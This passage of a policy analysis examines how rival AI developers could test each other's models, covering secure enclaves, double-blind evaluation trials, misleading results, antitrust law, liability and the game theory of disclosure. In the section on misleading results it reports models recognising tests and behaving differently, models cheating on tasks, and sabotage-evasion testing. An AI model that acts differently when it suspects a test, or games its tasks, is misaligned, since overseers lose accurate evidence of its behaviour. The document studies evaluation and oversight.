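The companies still have to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not work together against them, and that the software has no serious flaw. They also have to decide what the enclave releases to the tester. If the tester receives the model's answers, it can still use them for distillation, but if it receives only a score, it can't find grading errors like those in OpenAI's jailbreak test. The enclave could release a random sample of answers, enough for a person to check the grading but too few to be of much use for training.

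A tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test set beforehand. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string. Recovering the file from the string is impractical, but someone might guess the contents of a short file, so the tester should add random text to it. If the tester later shows the file to a trusted third party, that party can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the tester didn't swap in harder questions after seeing how the rival's model did.

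The fingerprint does not hide the questions from a developer that receives them through an API, and it does not show whether they were fair. A tester could also publish fingerprints for five test sets and reveal only the set on which its rival did worst, so the agreement should allow only one fingerprinted set per test.

### Trials of sealed and verifiable testing

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a small enclave trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a pilot to test whether the method was practical. The evaluation took less than two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). Anthropic could see the testing code but not the questions,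 and the institute could not see the weights. However, both the model and the questions were already public. OpenAI had released the model, GPT-2, in 2019, and the questions came from a public biology collection. The sample had only five rows, according to *Double Blind Evals*.

A 2026 trial used confidential questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. Google DeepMind announced the trial on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with unused questions from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test with its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,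 neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the responses.

*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, puts the extra computing from the hardware at less than 5%, citing a post by NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance on newer chips. Both figures come from NVIDIA, which makes and sells the chips. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements, code review and coordination between people now take more effort than the computing. The software has been expensive to build. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years for this work.

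The protection in the 2026 trial was also incomplete. Google couldn't rewrite all its private code with approved operations in the time available, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could fully check. Outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the software to confirm what was running, and Google's own services signed and verified the chip's record. A non-profit may accept that, but a competitor would have to trust Google, its rival, to certify the system protecting the competitor's test questions. Two competing developers would do better to use a cloud that neither owns and an independent verifier.

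The trial showed that the procedure works, but Trask and colleagues give no safety scores, so the trial is not evidence about Gemini's safety. It also differed greatly from the 2025 tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many. AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so a rival in AVERI's position could have kept them for distillation. Anthropic's automated auditor in the 2025 tests was itself a Claude model, so sealing that test would mean placing both companies' models in the same enclave.

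Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace some of the trust in hardware. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *NanoZK* (2026) uses these proofs to show that an answer came from the model the developer had announced, without revealing the weights. The proofs are small, at about 7 kilobytes per layer, but that figure covers models with an internal width of up to 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2.

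*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to training, which might let a developer show how it had made a model. Its benchmarks cover models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). A model with a trillion parameters would be more than 75 times as large as the biggest of these. The proving times come from adding up measurements of separate operations on artificial data, not from proving a complete training run. Enclaves are much closer to practical use for tests in the near future.

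### Signs that a result is misleading

A test can keep models and questions secret and still be inaccurate. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave OpenAI's models tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's built-in mechanism. With this setup, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations, most often by claiming to use a tool and ending their turn without doing so. Such errors can make a model look less capable, or safer, than it is.

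Malformed tool requests are the clearest sign of this problem. Poor results on ordinary tasks are another, and the tester can allow for them by comparing results on harmful and harmless tasks. Suppose one model completes 60% of the ordinary tasks and 12% of the hidden harmful ones, and another completes 30% and 6%. The first succeeds at sabotage twice as often, but each model's success rate on harmful tasks is one fifth of its rate on ordinary tasks, so the difference may come from general skill or the test harness rather than a particular ability to hide. SHADE-Arena uses this kind of comparison.

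A test's design can also favour one company's models. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations originally designed to trick its own models. Claude did well, but the test did not cover weaknesses that only Claude has. A ranking that changes from one test to another may be a sign of this bias. In Anthropic's main audit, o3 did as well as or better than the Claude models on most measures, but it showed no advantage over them when a different automated auditor searched for harmful outputs. Giving testers equal time to devise new attacks on each model would be fairer than replaying old ones.

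People can find grading errors by checking the automatic scores against a sample of conversations. In one case OpenAI describes, a landlord asked how to conceal discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, but the grader failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen applicants lawfully. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, so they also distorted the comparison between models.

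A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test. In OpenAI's tests, Opus 4 wrote that it might be facing a test of decision-making under pressure, and o3 called one impossible task a probable "honeypot". According to the passage Ivanov quotes, Apollo saw so many such remarks from Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Recognition is harder to detect when the model doesn't mention it, but testers can remove clues such as invented company names or implausibly convenient evidence and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

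More realistic tests help, but they require the developer to share more. Anthropic gave its automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code from deployed products. The auditor's average win rate on Anthropic's measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. A rival would need the tested developer to share this kind of material, which might reveal how that developer's products work. In separate work on realism, Anthropic wrote that it expected such changes to also reduce how often models recognize a test without saying so, but it did not yet have concrete evidence of how much.

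The released model may also differ from the one that rivals tested. A developer could make an innocent late change, or submit its best-behaved version and sell another. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best score. A fingerprint of the weights would reveal any change, even a harmless one, if a trusted party or an enclave could check which model was running.

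Without that check, the tester can set aside some prompts and try them again on the public version. If a model refused 190 of 200 dangerous requests before launch and only 160 afterwards, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a similar score does not prove that the two versions are the same. The tester should also allow for the filters and instructions that the public product adds.

### An illustrative two-week schedule

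The following schedule is an invented example for two developers that test each other's models over ten working days. The numbers are starting points for negotiation, not established standards.

| Working day | What both developers do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Choose two subjects to test, settle access and deletion rules, publish fingerprints of the test sets and models, and practise on a dummy model | Lawyers and security staff on both sides approve |
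| 1–2 | Run ordinary tasks in the tester's harness and compare the results with the developer's own harness | Fewer than 2% of runs contain tool errors |
| 3–5 | Test dangerous abilities and behaviour with the outside filters off | Each main result rests on at least 100 runs |
| 6 | Repeat part of the tests with the filters on | The tester has recorded which filters were active |
| 7 | Read 200 conversations by hand, looking for grading errors and signs that the model recognised the test | People agree with the automatic grader at least 95% of the time |
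| 8 | Share provisional findings, without the questions | Each developer lists the results it disputes |
| 9 | Have a neutral engineer repeat the disputed tests | The engineer records both sets of results |
| 10 | Hand over final findings and delete stored answers, except for a sealed copy with the engineer | Both sides confirm the deletion in writing |
| After launch | Try the set-aside prompts on the public version | Any difference is small enough to be due to chance |

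A tester that finds an immediate danger should report it the same day instead of waiting for day 8. The reading on day 7 would take about ten people a full working day if the conversations were as long as Anthropic's. Developers that want to use an enclave should have it working before day 1, since the legal and code reviews could easily take the whole two weeks.

The example allows ten working days, half of what AEF-1 suggests is often necessary, so it covers only two subjects. If a developer fixes a fault and submits a new version on day 8, its rival has time to repeat only a small part of the tests. The agreement should therefore specify which changes restart the ten days. Otherwise, a developer could pass the tests and then make major changes to the model in the last two days.

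## Reporting results and deciding on release within the law

By day 8 of the ten-day schedule, each tester has provisional findings about a model that its rival hopes to launch within days. The members should decide before testing starts what will happen to those findings, because once the results are in, each will favour the rule that suits its own.

### From a finding to a release decision

The tested developer should see a finding first, because it can fix the fault and may notice a mistake in the test. But if nobody else has a copy, the two companies can agree to hide the finding. The tester should therefore send a sealed copy at the same time to a neutral party, such as the engineer who repeats disputed tests.

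Under the schedule, the developer then has one working day to list the results it disputes. That is rarely enough time to explain why, so it could have another five days to publish a full answer. If it misses the first deadline, the results should stand as undisputed. Otherwise, it could delay the process until launch day by not answering.

Some disputes are about facts, such as whether a tool error made a model look dangerous, and the neutral engineer can settle these by repeating the test. Others are about how serious a result is. Two companies can agree that a model helped with 12 of 200 forbidden chemistry requests but disagree about whether that is too many. Members can prevent many of these disputes by setting a numerical alarm level before the test. A panel with no employees of either company could decide the rest.

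Members should at least publish a list of the models they tested, showing the tester, date and version for each, and whether the result reached the alarm level. The developer's reply should appear alongside. Members should share the wording of a successful jailbreak only with developers that may need to fix the same weakness.

The members also have to decide how a finding affects the launch. The weakest rule lets the developer launch without comment. A stronger rule requires it to publish its reasons if it launches with a serious finding unresolved, and the strongest blocks the launch until an outsider is satisfied. Musk's public warning without a veto falls between these extremes. A power to block would protect the public best if testers were always right and honest, but it would also let a company delay its rival's product, and it is the hardest of these rules to defend under competition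 law.

### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and a tester catches 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so 80 of its 125 flags, or 64%, are correct.

A tester that competes with the developer has a reason to flag more models, and it can do so without lying, by reporting the worst of several runs or trying new prompts until one works. If this raises the share of sound models it flags to 30%, it produces 270 false alarms along with the 80 real ones, so only 23% of its alarms are correct.

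Suppose a neutral engineer repeats the test on every flagged model. Like the first tester, the engineer catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound models, and the two make mistakes independently.

| | Honest tester | Self-interested tester |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 45 | 270 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 64% | 23% |
| Chance that it is right if the repeat confirms it | 97% | 83% |
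| Chance that it is right if the repeat does not | 27% | 6% |

The repeat test undoes most of the damage from exaggeration, but it also misses 16 of the 80 real faults. If an honest tester raises an alarm and the engineer can't confirm it, the model still has a 27% chance of being faulty, almost three times the rate for models in general. In that case the members should run a third test before clearing the model.

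These figures depend heavily on the engineer making different mistakes from the tester. Suppose half of the 270 false alarms come from a flaw that both tests share, such as a faulty automatic grader. The engineer then confirms about 142 false alarms and 64 real ones, so only 31% of confirmed alarms are real. Repeating the test with new questions and a different grader is therefore worth the extra work.

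The number of alarms a tester raises can also help show whether it is self-interested. If four developers each release four models a year, each tester runs 12 tests a year. An honest tester would raise four or more alarms in about 5% of years, and the self-interested one in about 65%.

Members could instead require two of a model's three rival testers to agree before a finding counts. If all three are honest and make independent mistakes, this rule catches 90% of faulty models and 93% of its alarms are correct, both better than with a single tester. If all three exaggerate, only 32% of its alarms are correct. Three rivals of a leading developer may well share a motive to exaggerate, so their agreement is a poor substitute for a repeat test by a neutral party.

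### Silence in exchange for silence

A tester may also report too little. Suppose A and B each find a serious fault in the other's model. Publishing a finding costs the tested developer 5 in lost sales and earns the publisher 1. If both publish, each loses 4, and if neither does, each gets 0.

In a single round, each company would still gain 1 by publishing, whatever the other did. But these companies would test each other repeatedly, and one that publishes can expect its rival to retaliate next time. Repetition can therefore sustain a cover-up just as it can sustain a testing agreement. The companies don't need to find faults in the same round, because one that keeps quiet now can expect the other to return the favour later.

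A sealed copy held by a neutral party makes such a deal harder to hide. The neutral party could also publish all results on a fixed date, so no developer has to choose to accuse a rival. Having several testers also helps. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of finding D's fault, there is a 99% chance that at least one finds it, and every developer that found it would have to join the cover-up. The engineer could occasionally submit a model with a planted fault to check that testers report it.

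The danger is greatest when only two companies take part. Ehsan (2026), writing for investors in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could raise barriers to new competitors without making models much safer.

### When withholding a result reveals it

An agreement might let each developer keep its results private, but the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why this freedom can be of little use.

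Suppose four developers' models score 9, 7, 5 and 3 out of 10 on a safety test. Customers know the four scores but not which model got which. If nobody publishes, customers assume each model scored the average, 6, so the developers with 9 and 7 do better by publishing their scores. Customers then assume that a silent developer has 5 or 3, an average of 4, so the developer with 5 publishes too. Only the developer with 3 is left, and customers can work out its score from its silence.

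The argument holds only if results are easy to publish and possible to verify, and customers know they exist. Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having a result, and customers can't tell which ones do. Because a silent developer may have nothing to publish, customers assume it would score about 5.3, so developers that scored 5 and 3 both gain by staying silent. A public list of tested models is therefore useful even if the scores stay private.

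A developer that runs its own tests can also avoid bad news by not testing for it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) analyses a party that starts out uninformed and privately chooses both which tests to run and which results to reveal. A developer no longer chooses the tests when its rivals design them.

Being able to disclose hard evidence can also leave a party worse off. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds this in some equilibria when the other side, once it knows the truth, would offer terms that leave the discloser with no gain. The market leader that wants a payment for joining could be in this position. If it proves what joining costs, the others can offer just enough to cover that cost, and if it refuses, they may infer that the cost is low.

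### Disclosure that depends on a rival's commitment

A developer may be willing to tell a rival about a fault if the rival will use the information for repairs, but not if the rival will use it in advertising. Suppose developer A knows of a fault that developer B's model may share, and B knows of a different one. If they swap this information and make repairs, each gains 2. If B uses A's information to win customers instead, B gains 3 and A loses 5. An unconditional promise to disclose would be a mistake for A, because B would use the information to win customers and gain 3 rather than 2.

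The conditional promises in DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* avoid this. A would share its finding only if B had bound itself to share its own and to use A's for repairs. B then gets 2 if it commits and 0 if it doesn't, so it commits.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes require the parties to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Companies could instead use a contract under which a neutral party holds both lists of faults and releases them together once both companies have signed. To keep the companies from agreeing to stay silent about each other's faults, the contract should set a date on which the neutral party publishes an outline of both lists.

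### Coordinated pausing

A fault in one model can be a reason to delay others. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme based on this idea. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of safety cooperation and US competition law, sets out the scheme's five steps.

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
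2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, pause their own work on similar models and hold back related research too.
4. During the pause, the developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

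Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which Felstead assesses for legal risk.

| Version | How it works | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers face public pressure to pause but make no promises | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with each other to have their models tested, report failures and pause | Considerable |
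| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

In the mutual auditor version, the auditor tests every frontier model the participating developers build. Each developer promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Developers don't have to open their models to rivals, and the auditor has no competing product that would benefit from a false alarm.

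However, the group might pause very often. With the honest tester's error rates, each model has a 12.5% chance of triggering an alarm. If four developers each submit one model, there is a 41% chance that at least one triggers an alarm and pauses the whole group. With nine developers, the chance is 70%. Requiring a neutral repeat test to confirm each alarm lowers these chances to 24% and 46%.

A pause also harms some developers more than others. A developer far behind the leader may lose little when its model fails and everyone has to pause, while the leader loses weeks because of a fault in someone else's product. The leader therefore has a reason to press the auditor to pass its rivals' models, or to argue that its own model isn't "similar". Competitors also learn from the announcement of a failure that a dangerous capability is within reach. A developer outside the scheme can keep working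 and launch first.

Felstead objects that using separate contracts may not solve the legal problem, because one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output, much as a direct agreement between them would. He thinks an independent auditor, using objective tests that leave no room for discretion, might help persuade a court to weigh the scheme's benefits.

Developers may get part of the effect without promising to pause. Because rival models resemble one another, a developer that learns of a fault in a rival's model has its own reason to stop and check. If it makes that decision alone, it is pausing voluntarily, which carries the least legal risk of the three versions that don't rely on a government order.

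### Sharing results and agreeing to wait under US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, meaning that courts don't weigh their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

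After sharing test results, each developer can still decide what to sell and when. Felstead thinks cross-testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most such work would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay a product takes away that choice and keeps the product from customers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that even a compelling safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restriction on output. It contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

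In joint pre-deployment testing, a tester learns what its rival is about to sell and roughly when. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists projected release dates among the information that can help competitors coordinate. Developers can limit this risk by keeping the testers apart from the staff who set prices and launch dates. The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025 avoided the problem by using public models, and Felstead raises the possibility that fear of regulators was the reason.

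The waiting period is harder to defend, because a plaintiff could describe the members' promise not to launch until testing is over as an agreement to delay. A safer clause would require each developer to submit a near-final model ten working days before a launch date it chooses, and leave the release decision to the developer. But if each member can still launch whenever it likes, the others are less sure that it will wait, so they have more reason to rush.

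The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 partly protects qualifying joint ventures by guaranteeing that courts will judge them under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the authorities can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act covers activities such as testing and exchanging research information, but not agreements that restrict marketing or distribution. The guarantee covers only people making or performing a contract, so an informal call between chief executives every few weeks, as Musk suggested in July, might not qualify.

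Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also supports a new exemption for exchanging information about the risks of frontier models, based on a 2015 law that protects companies sharing information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill. Without new legislation, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research. Developers can also ask the department to review a specific plan and say whether it would object. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and a new administration can change its enforcement priorities.

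### Waivers, guidance and bills in 2026

The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article by aicentral that is sceptical of the industry's safety cooperation, reported that the agencies had begun an inquiry into replacements in February and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued nothing since.

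The question became more pressing in September, when Amodei called for slower AI development. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that a few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

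These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lehane was talking about coordination on safety, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development, which is much closer to restricting output. OpenAI's confidence is therefore some evidence that companies can share test results without new legal protection, but it is little evidence of whether they could agree to a joint delay. It is also one company's reading of the law and doesn't bind a court.

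Officials were more willing to discuss safety cooperation than to exempt it from antitrust law. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said people should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since both can protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to a few large companies writing the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, then leading the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration.

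According to Mondaq, the department was considering new guidance. This could follow a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That approach would work well for reports of jailbreaks and other weaknesses, but much less well for release timing. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over waivers suggests.

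Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It would cover many findings from joint testing but not an agreement to delay a product. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, however, Claims Journal described the odds of any proposal passing before the end of the year as slim.

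Another bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers obeying such an order wouldn't need an antitrust exemption, because the delay would come from the government rather than from an agreement between them.

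AI companies still sought protection for a joint slowdown. On 7 October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. A new lawsuit challenged alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether coordinating the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection.

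For now, developers planning joint tests have to rely on careful drafting. Mondaq advises companies to define the collaboration narrowly, limit the sensitive information they exchange, keep their decisions independent and consider whether they are excluding competitors. Exclusion is also a concern in the fallback, where members keep findings from a developer that refused to join. Members should be able to show that this restriction protects the testing, for example because the outsider wouldn't accept the confidentiality rules. The restriction will be harder to defend if its main purpose is to take customers from the outsider.

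### How EU law compares

The EU's basic rule is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting production or technical development. It exempts agreements that bring enough benefits and meet other conditions, such as giving consumers a fair share of those benefits. According to a 2023 EU regulation quoted by Felstead, joint research is likely to contribute most to progress when the partners bring complementary skills. Rivals that test each other's models with different methods fit that description better than rivals that agree to wait.

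The EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition in AI mitigates risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*), so EU regulators might not welcome a joint slowdown. But EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, which produces some common safety practice without an agreement between competitors.

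### Does a written warning raise liability?

Musk's case for testing without a veto depends on developers' fear of lawsuits. Ehsan quotes him as saying that if a developer released a model despite a rival's warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

A written record of faults may also be a reason not to join. Ehsan points out that the first company to accept testing creates such a record, while a company that stays out avoids one. He reports that OpenAI and Anthropic drew up contracts for mutual testing but abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Their lawyers may have worried about such a record, but he gives no evidence that they did.

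Whether joint testing raises or lowers a developer's expected liability depends on how it responds to the warnings. Suppose 10% of models are faulty, half of the faulty ones cause an accident, and each accident leads to claims of 100. Suppose also that courts hold a developer liable 30% of the time if it had no warning and 80% of the time if it ignored one. A developer that doesn't join then has an expected liability of 1.5. If testers catch 80% of faults, a developer that joins has an expected liability of 0.3 if it repairs every fault they find, and 3.5 if it ignores every warning. Joining lowers its expected liability if it acts on more than about 63% of the correct warnings.

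These figures may also understate the outsider's expected liability. In negligence cases, courts generally consider what a reasonably careful company would have found out, as well as what the company actually knew. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although carrying them was not yet standard practice. A court might take a similar view of a developer that turned down a test its rivals were offering. If that raised the outsider's chance of being held liable from 30% to 60%, its expected liability would double to 3, not far below that of the member that ignores every warning.

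This argument is stronger once joint testing is common and inexpensive. A developer that refuses the first such agreement can say that the tests were unproven, or that they would have exposed its secrets to a competitor. If only 23% of a tester's warnings are correct, a developer can also reasonably argue that ignoring one was not careless, especially if it promptly published a reply and a neutral party repeated the test and found nothing.

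Liability also deters a company less when the possible harm exceeds its assets. A company with assets of $50 billion could pay for at most a tenth of the damage from a $500 billion disaster. The victims would also have to trace the harm to that company's model and, if their case relied on the warning, show that it concerned the fault that hurt them.

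## Why participation falls and how to keep developers in

A developer that has let a rival test its model can participate less the next time, or not at all. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a dispute over access within weeks of finishing their 2025 tests, and it is unclear whether they agreed to test each other again.

### The access dispute of 2025

In August 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Anthropic blocked OpenAI from using Claude through the API. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while preparing the launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering its models or using them to develop competing products. WIRED reported that OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared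 Claude with its own models on programming, creative writing and harmful requests, including some about self-harm.

OpenAI said that it respected the decision but found it disappointing, and that it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return. Anthropic said it would still allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", but did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify.

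The companies published the results of their joint exercise anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* remarked on the timing, since Anthropic had barred OpenAI earlier that month. Their commercial relationship had already been worsening during the tests. The Decoder notes that in June, Anthropic withdrew most Claude access from the coding tool Windsurf after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited scarce computing power but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

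None of these accounts links the ban to the safety tests, but the dispute points to a practical problem. A batch of harmful prompts looks much the same in a log whether the sender is looking for faults or comparing the model with its own next product. Developers that test each other's models would benefit from using separate accounts for the agreed tests, so that a dispute over ordinary use doesn't stop the tests as well.

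### The contract talks reported in 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had negotiated a binding contract for mutual testing. According to a summary by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models and keep none of the other's data. Lawyers were working to finalise the agreement early in 2026. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

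Other outlets disagreed about whether the talks were continuing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that details might change "as negotiations continue", and Mint also described the talks as under way. Two days later, Ehsan repeated a podcast's statement that the companies had abandoned the deal. All of these accounts come from a story in The Information. Its headline uses the past tense to describe the companies nearing a deal, and its opening lines place the idea in "the recent past". This wording makes it look unlikely that talks were still under way in September, but it doesn't show that anyone abandoned the deal, because the source quoted by SBS did not know whether the companies had concluded it.

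The cause is even less certain. Ehsan suggests trade secrets, distillation and liability, but this is his own analysis. Antitrust fears are another possible cause, and SBS mentions a class action that paying subscribers filed on 20 September over the industry's talk of slowing down. The lawyers worked on the contract months before that lawsuit, so it can't explain any failure to finish the contract in the spring.

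Even if signed, the contract would have covered only models already on sale, not the pre-deployment testing Musk wants. It would have repeated the 2025 exercise under legally binding terms. The ban on keeping data would also have addressed part of Anthropic's complaint about GPT-5, although no report says this was its purpose.

Neither company has since announced such a contract. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will see some unreleased models and training data, which is more than Anthropic would have seen under the reported contract. OpenAI was therefore willing to show some unreleased models to an outside evaluator that doesn't compete with it. It is unknown whether these agreements replaced the talks with Anthropic.

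### How cooperation declines in experiments

Economists have studied why cooperation tends to fade by running public-goods experiments, in which each person decides how much of their own money to put into a project that benefits the whole group.

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. This is the same ratio as in the four-developer example, so a purely selfish student would contribute nothing.

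Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table counted for one randomly chosen student in each group, while the other three paid their ordinary contributions, so the answers in the table had real money at stake. The students played only once, so they could not use a generous answer to build goodwill for later.

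About half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% were free-riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Another 14% gave more as others' contributions rose to a certain point, then gave less as those contributions rose further. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) tested what this does over time in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*. The 140 participants filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Before learning each round's results, they guessed what the others would give. This time 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders. Contributions fell over the ten rounds, and the tables and guesses helped explain why. People gave a little less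 than they expected from others, so contributions fell short of their guesses. They then lowered their guesses for the next round and again gave less than they guessed others would. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that this partial matching would pull contributions down even without outright free-riders.

The same arithmetic applies to testing. Suppose four developers each start by giving their rivals ten working days of access, and in every later round each gives 90% of the average the others gave in the previous round. By the eighth round they are all giving fewer than five days, although none of them decided to free-ride. Access falls much faster if one developer gives none from the start. Even if the other three start at ten days and then match the previous round's average exactly, they give 6.7 days in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth.

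### Do companies behave like students?

The pattern among students is fairly robust, but the reason for it is less certain. In *Conditional Cooperation* (2018), Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled 17 studies that used the same method. They classified about three fifths of participants as conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, and about a fifth as free-riders. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play a public-goods game with computers, which gain nothing from contributions. Many participants still gave more when the computers did, and these participants tended to misunderstand the game's payoffs. A company that has worked out its payoffs is less likely to cooperate by mistake.

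Companies also decide in groups. In *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?*, Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher (2012) reviewed experiments and found that groups usually come closer than individuals to the selfish choice that game theory predicts. The shares of conditional cooperators and free-riders among students are therefore a poor guide to how many AI developers would cooperate.

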